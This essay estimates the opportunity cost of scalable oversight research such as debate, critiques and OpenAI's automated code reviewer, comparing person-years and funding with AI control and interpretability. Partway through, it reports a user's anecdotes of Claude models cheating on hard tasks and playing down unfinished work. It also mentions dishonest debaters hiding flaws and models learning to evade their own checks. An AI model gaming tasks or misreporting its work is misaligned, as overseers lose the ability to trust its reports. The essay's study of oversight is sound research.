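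Engineers change their code in response to about 53% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead to a revision. If it leaves one comment on each change it flags, its comments lead to revisions of about one in six of these Codex changes.

Trębacz, in a talk of the same title, presented this as scalable oversight in practice. It fits her definition, since she wants people's ability to verify code to grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it. It is less clear whether the reviewer helps with work people cannot judge. One of the team's main tests used only problems that people had already identified, so it gives little evidence about problems they would miss. The reviewer and the coding agent also use the same underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning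 to get round its own checks.

It is hard to say how much credit the earlier research deserves. OpenAI sells a coding agent, so it would have wanted an automatic reviewer anyway. If the research on critiques brought the reviewer forward by six months, it deserves credit for six months of the benefits. Some of the staff may also have come from that research. One of the reviewer's authors, Sam Arnesen, appears to be the Samuel Arnesen who led New York University's 2024 debate paper.

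Companies also use AI feedback in training. Anthropic developed Constitutional AI to do this. Trębacz and colleagues say OpenAI relies on automated checks when it trains models to write code, and that it lets those checks be oversensitive because catching mistakes matters more in training than avoiding false alarms.

Only the broad definition includes any of this. So far, the narrow methods have been valuable mostly for what researchers have learned, such as that debates between people help a judge with long texts, and that a dishonest debater can hide a flaw among many hard questions. A year of that work might be worth 0.2 to 1.2 times as much as a year in the best alternative, with a middle value of 0.6. These numbers are judgements, and readers can substitute their own in the formula.

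### Who could have moved

Whether a company would have spent its debate budget on other safety work depends on why it funded debate research. A company that keeps a safety team to reassure its staff and regulators would probably have had the team study another safety problem, while one that expected better feedback to produce better models would probably have moved the researchers to product work.

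Researchers seem to have been easier to redirect to other safety work than compute. Most of Google DeepMind's safety researchers choose their own projects, so someone who gave up on debate could have joined colleagues in interpretability. Several members of OpenAI's Superalignment team stayed in safety research after the company closed the team. But nothing suggests that OpenAI gave another safety team the compute it had refused them.

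Specialist theorists look harder to move, because someone who proves theorems about debate can't easily start building monitors for AI agents. But a debate theorist had at least one other safety problem to work on. Research on heuristic arguments has already produced open conjectures in complexity theory, the branch of mathematics behind debate. In 2026 Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau left the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to help found Resolution, the non-profit with the $160 million grant. Resolution lists heuristic arguments among its five areas of interest, along with oversight, learning theory, game theory, and recurring patterns in how models behave.

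Some theorists would never have worked on safety without research on debate. If a mathematician would otherwise have studied auctions, the time she spent on debate was not taken from other safety work.

Earmarked grants can often fund a wide range of research. UK AISI describes alignment as research on building AI that follows human intent and remains under human control. The Alignment Project could therefore have given any money it spent on debate to one of the 41 shortlisted proposals it turned down. Business Today reported that OpenAI had no say in the selection, so its contribution did not narrow that choice. But OpenAI wanted to support work outside frontier companies, so without the fund it might not have spent the $7.5 million on safety at all.

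Large grants can also be arranged quickly. Resolution says Coefficient Giving took six weeks from the first conversation to confirm the $160 million. Experienced researchers are harder to find. Resolution calls their shortage one of the bottlenecks to spending money on alignment, and admits that its own hiring may make it worse. Moving a million dollars from debate to other research would therefore have bought less work than the amount suggests, unless the debate researchers had moved too.

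The following shares are guesses that fit this evidence:

| Group | Person-years | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company researchers | 72 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Researchers at the other four teams | 32 | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Fellows and others | 15 | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| **Redirectable person-years** | **119** | **52** | **82** | **104** |

The central redirectable share is 69%, well above the half in the worked example.

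### What the alternative was worth

Almost any research programme has an opportunity cost when compared with the alternative that looks best in hindsight. A fairer comparison is with what a sensible funder would have chosen at the time.

In 2023 or 2024, the alternative to scalable oversight research could easily have been work on sparse autoencoders, the main tool of the sparse coding branch of interpretability. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers focused on them, got mostly negative results on practical tasks, and moved most of their effort elsewhere. Research on monitoring a model's written reasoning has gone much better, but Shah and Farquhar recall that the prevailing opinion at first was that this reasoning didn't reflect how the model reached its answer and so was nearly useless.

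Suppose a funder had split the redirectable researchers equally between autoencoders, where a person-year turned out to be worth 0.2, and monitoring, where it turned out to be worth 1. The average would have been 0.6, the same as the middle value for oversight, so the loss would have been zero.

Groups that evaluate models had 63 FTEs in 2023, many more than oversight had under the narrow definition. But according to the summary of Wiblin's interview, Rohin Shah now wants the safety community to stop pursuing pre-deployment evaluations.

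AI control is a stronger candidate. Bodkin and colleagues note that people already apply control techniques to running AI agents, although nobody has demonstrated a full safety case that relies on them. A funder who backed control early would probably have done better so far than one who backed debate.

The size of the field that receives the researchers also matters. Suppose a field's value grows with the logarithm of its size, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Adding *m* people to a field of *n* then gives:

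value added = *k* × ln((*n* + *m*) ÷ *n*)

Here *k* is the field's importance. Adding 30 people to post-training teams of 500 is worth 0.06*k*, while adding them to a safety field of 20 is worth 0.92*k*. Post-training would have to be about 16 times as important as safety for the two additions to be worth the same.

This probably undervalues post-training, because a few safety specialists can do work there that their colleagues would not get to. A newer group at Google DeepMind picks projects likely to carry over to future systems and works with the Gemini teams to put the results into production. It has studied how different parts of post-training affect Gemini's safety, and why simple filters on training data fail. If Shah is right that it is now harder to put safety work into practice than to do the research, the thirty-first person who can do it may be worth more than the logarithm implies.

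The same arithmetic weakens the critics' case against oversight research, which is itself a small field, averaging about 13 FTEs since 2018 under the narrow definition. Moving six of them to an equally important field of 20 would add 0.26*k* there and subtract 0.62*k* from oversight. If the other field had only five, the move would add 0.79*k* there, for a modest net gain of 0.17*k*.

Redirecting resources from oversight to another field therefore makes sense mainly when that field is even smaller or more important. Model organisms and the risks of interacting AI systems may have been small enough, judging by how few papers companies had published on them by mid-2024. However, a logarithm is only a guess at how returns diminish. A field with five people may lack the mentors and shared tools to make good use of six more.

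### What critics and supporters argue

Bodkin and colleagues know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, the part of the problem they expect to arise first.

OpenAI's code reviewer is a partial answer, since it works at that volume. But Bodkin and colleagues want people to understand what they approve, and engineers may read less carefully when an automatic reviewer has found nothing wrong. Trębacz and colleagues themselves call over-reliance a serious risk. Bodkin and colleagues propose something closer to an oral examination, in which independent auditors pick a piece of work and the people responsible have to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can.

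Some critics go further and argue that improving debate could be harmful, because a method that hides the symptoms of a badly aligned model might persuade a company to continue when it should stop. They would rather researchers studied how debate fails. Debate researchers have already done a good deal of this, and discovered the problem of obfuscated arguments in their own experiments. The objection is stronger against experiments meant only to raise a score.

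Customer demand for reliable products will push companies to solve the problem only if customers can recognise good work. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives examples from everyday use. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to restructure some code. It added new functions but left the program using the old ones, did no testing and played down how much it had left undone.

On some very hard tasks, the author saw the next version, Opus 4.6, cheat well over half the time. These are one user's anecdotes about unusually demanding tasks. The author expects companies to fix many of the specific faults, but expects the tendency to make poor work look good to last longest on tasks that are hard to check, where oversight methods should help most.

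Safety research is one of those tasks, and AI systems are starting to do it. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of experimental work, including testing and improving scalable oversight. That would help with conceptual research, where having people think about an answer is a fairly weak way to check it.

Automation could make past oversight research seem more or less worthwhile. Anthropic's agents got better results on weak-to-strong training than two researchers did in a week, at a cost of about $18,000. If agents can repeat years of experiments that cheaply, the original researchers only got their results sooner. But somebody has to decide whether to trust the agents' work, and a good method for deciding becomes more valuable as agents produce more.

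People who agree about the danger still disagree about research priorities. One reader of the post on misaligned AIs thought the safety community had overinvested in research on scheming (an AI system secretly working against its developers) relative to scalable oversight. The post's author agreed that research on getting good work from AI on hard-to-check tasks had been neglected, but thought control and model organisms had been neglected too.

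The author guessed that about a third of the risk comes from schemers up to the point where AI systems can replace human researchers, and that two thirds comes later. Even so, the author wanted roughly 1.5 times as much effort on the earlier schemers as on preparing to hand research over to AI, because progress on the handover is harder.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who put OpenAI's team at seven people, complained in 2023 that alignment research was far too small. He compared about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning, and called for billion-dollar projects. He thought plans built on scalable oversight were probably the most plausible available, but not ambitious enough to be the only ones.

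Even if his complaint is right, the opportunity cost could be large or zero. A field can be far too small and still have its few researchers working on the wrong problem. But if the extra researchers come from work on making AI more capable, hiring them for oversight takes nothing from other safety research.

Resolution, which aims to have 40 to 80 FTEs within two years, would expand the field as part of a research portfolio. If a fifth of them worked on oversight, that would be 8 to 16 people, about as many as the whole narrow field has averaged since 2018. Its founders believe that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental.

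They also concede that debate may fail without help from other fields. Learning theory, for instance, might show whether practical training can reach the level of play that debate needs. If the fields depend on one another in this way, moving every oversight researcher to learning theory would make some of the learning theory less useful.

### A range for the loss

The next table uses the redirectable person-years and values suggested above. It converts losses to dollars at the narrow field's average of about $480,000 per person-year, which includes compute and paid judges.

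| View of the narrow field | Redirectable person-years | Value of oversight work | Loss in person-years | Loss in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 104 | 0.2 | 83 | $40 million |
| Middle | 82 | 0.6 | 33 | $16 million |
| Favourable | 82 | 1.2 | −16 | −$8 million |

In the middle case, the loss equals the work of fewer than four full-time researchers over nine years. The loss would be 14 person-years using the lowest total for the field's effort (50 person-years) and 52 using the highest (187). The value of the work matters more than the total effort, since it can turn the loss into a gain.

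The broad definition adds another 119 person-years but much less loss. Because companies use AI feedback and critique models, a year of research on them might be worth 0.9. Companies would also have put many of these researchers on products, so perhaps 40% of their time could have gone to other safety work:

119 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.9) ≈ 5 person-years

That brings the middle estimate to 38. Applying the narrow field's values to all 238 person-years would give a higher figure, 66, because it would count methods that companies use as unused.

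### Small shares of large budgets

These amounts are tiny compared with the AI industry's spending. Frontier AI companies employ more than 17,000 people. If each costs $500,000 a year before stock, the total is $8.5 billion a year. Everything the narrow field has spent since 2018 would cover about two and a half days of that. OpenAI's stock awards came to about $6 billion in 2025, roughly 100 times the narrow field's total cost. With data-centre construction included, the industry spends something like $500 for every dollar that goes to AI safety of any kind.

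Oversight is a larger share of safety research. Technical safety researchers have put in about 3,200 person-years since 2018, assuming the field grew by 26% a year to reach McAleese's count of 604 full-time equivalents in 2025 and has kept growing at that rate. Narrow oversight work accounts for about 4% of that time, and broad oversight work for about 7%. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, narrow oversight work has taken about 15% of safety researchers' time since 2022.

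The comparison with industry spending is a poor measure of opportunity cost, because almost none of that money would have gone to safety. The share of safety researchers' time is more relevant, but even a small share can mean a large loss. Suppose that 4 of every 100 safety researchers work on oversight, and that all 100 produce equal value. If those four could have done work ten times as valuable on another problem, the field's total output would have been 36% higher. If their work on the other problem would have been only 10% more valuable, the gain would have been 0.4%.

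Counting person-years also assumes that researchers are interchangeable. Irving, Christiano and Leike led the first papers on debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling, respectively. Each of them could have started a different line of research, and Christiano later did. If some neglected field needed a founder more than extra staff, a few years of their time may have been worth far more than their share of the total, which would make the middle estimate too low.
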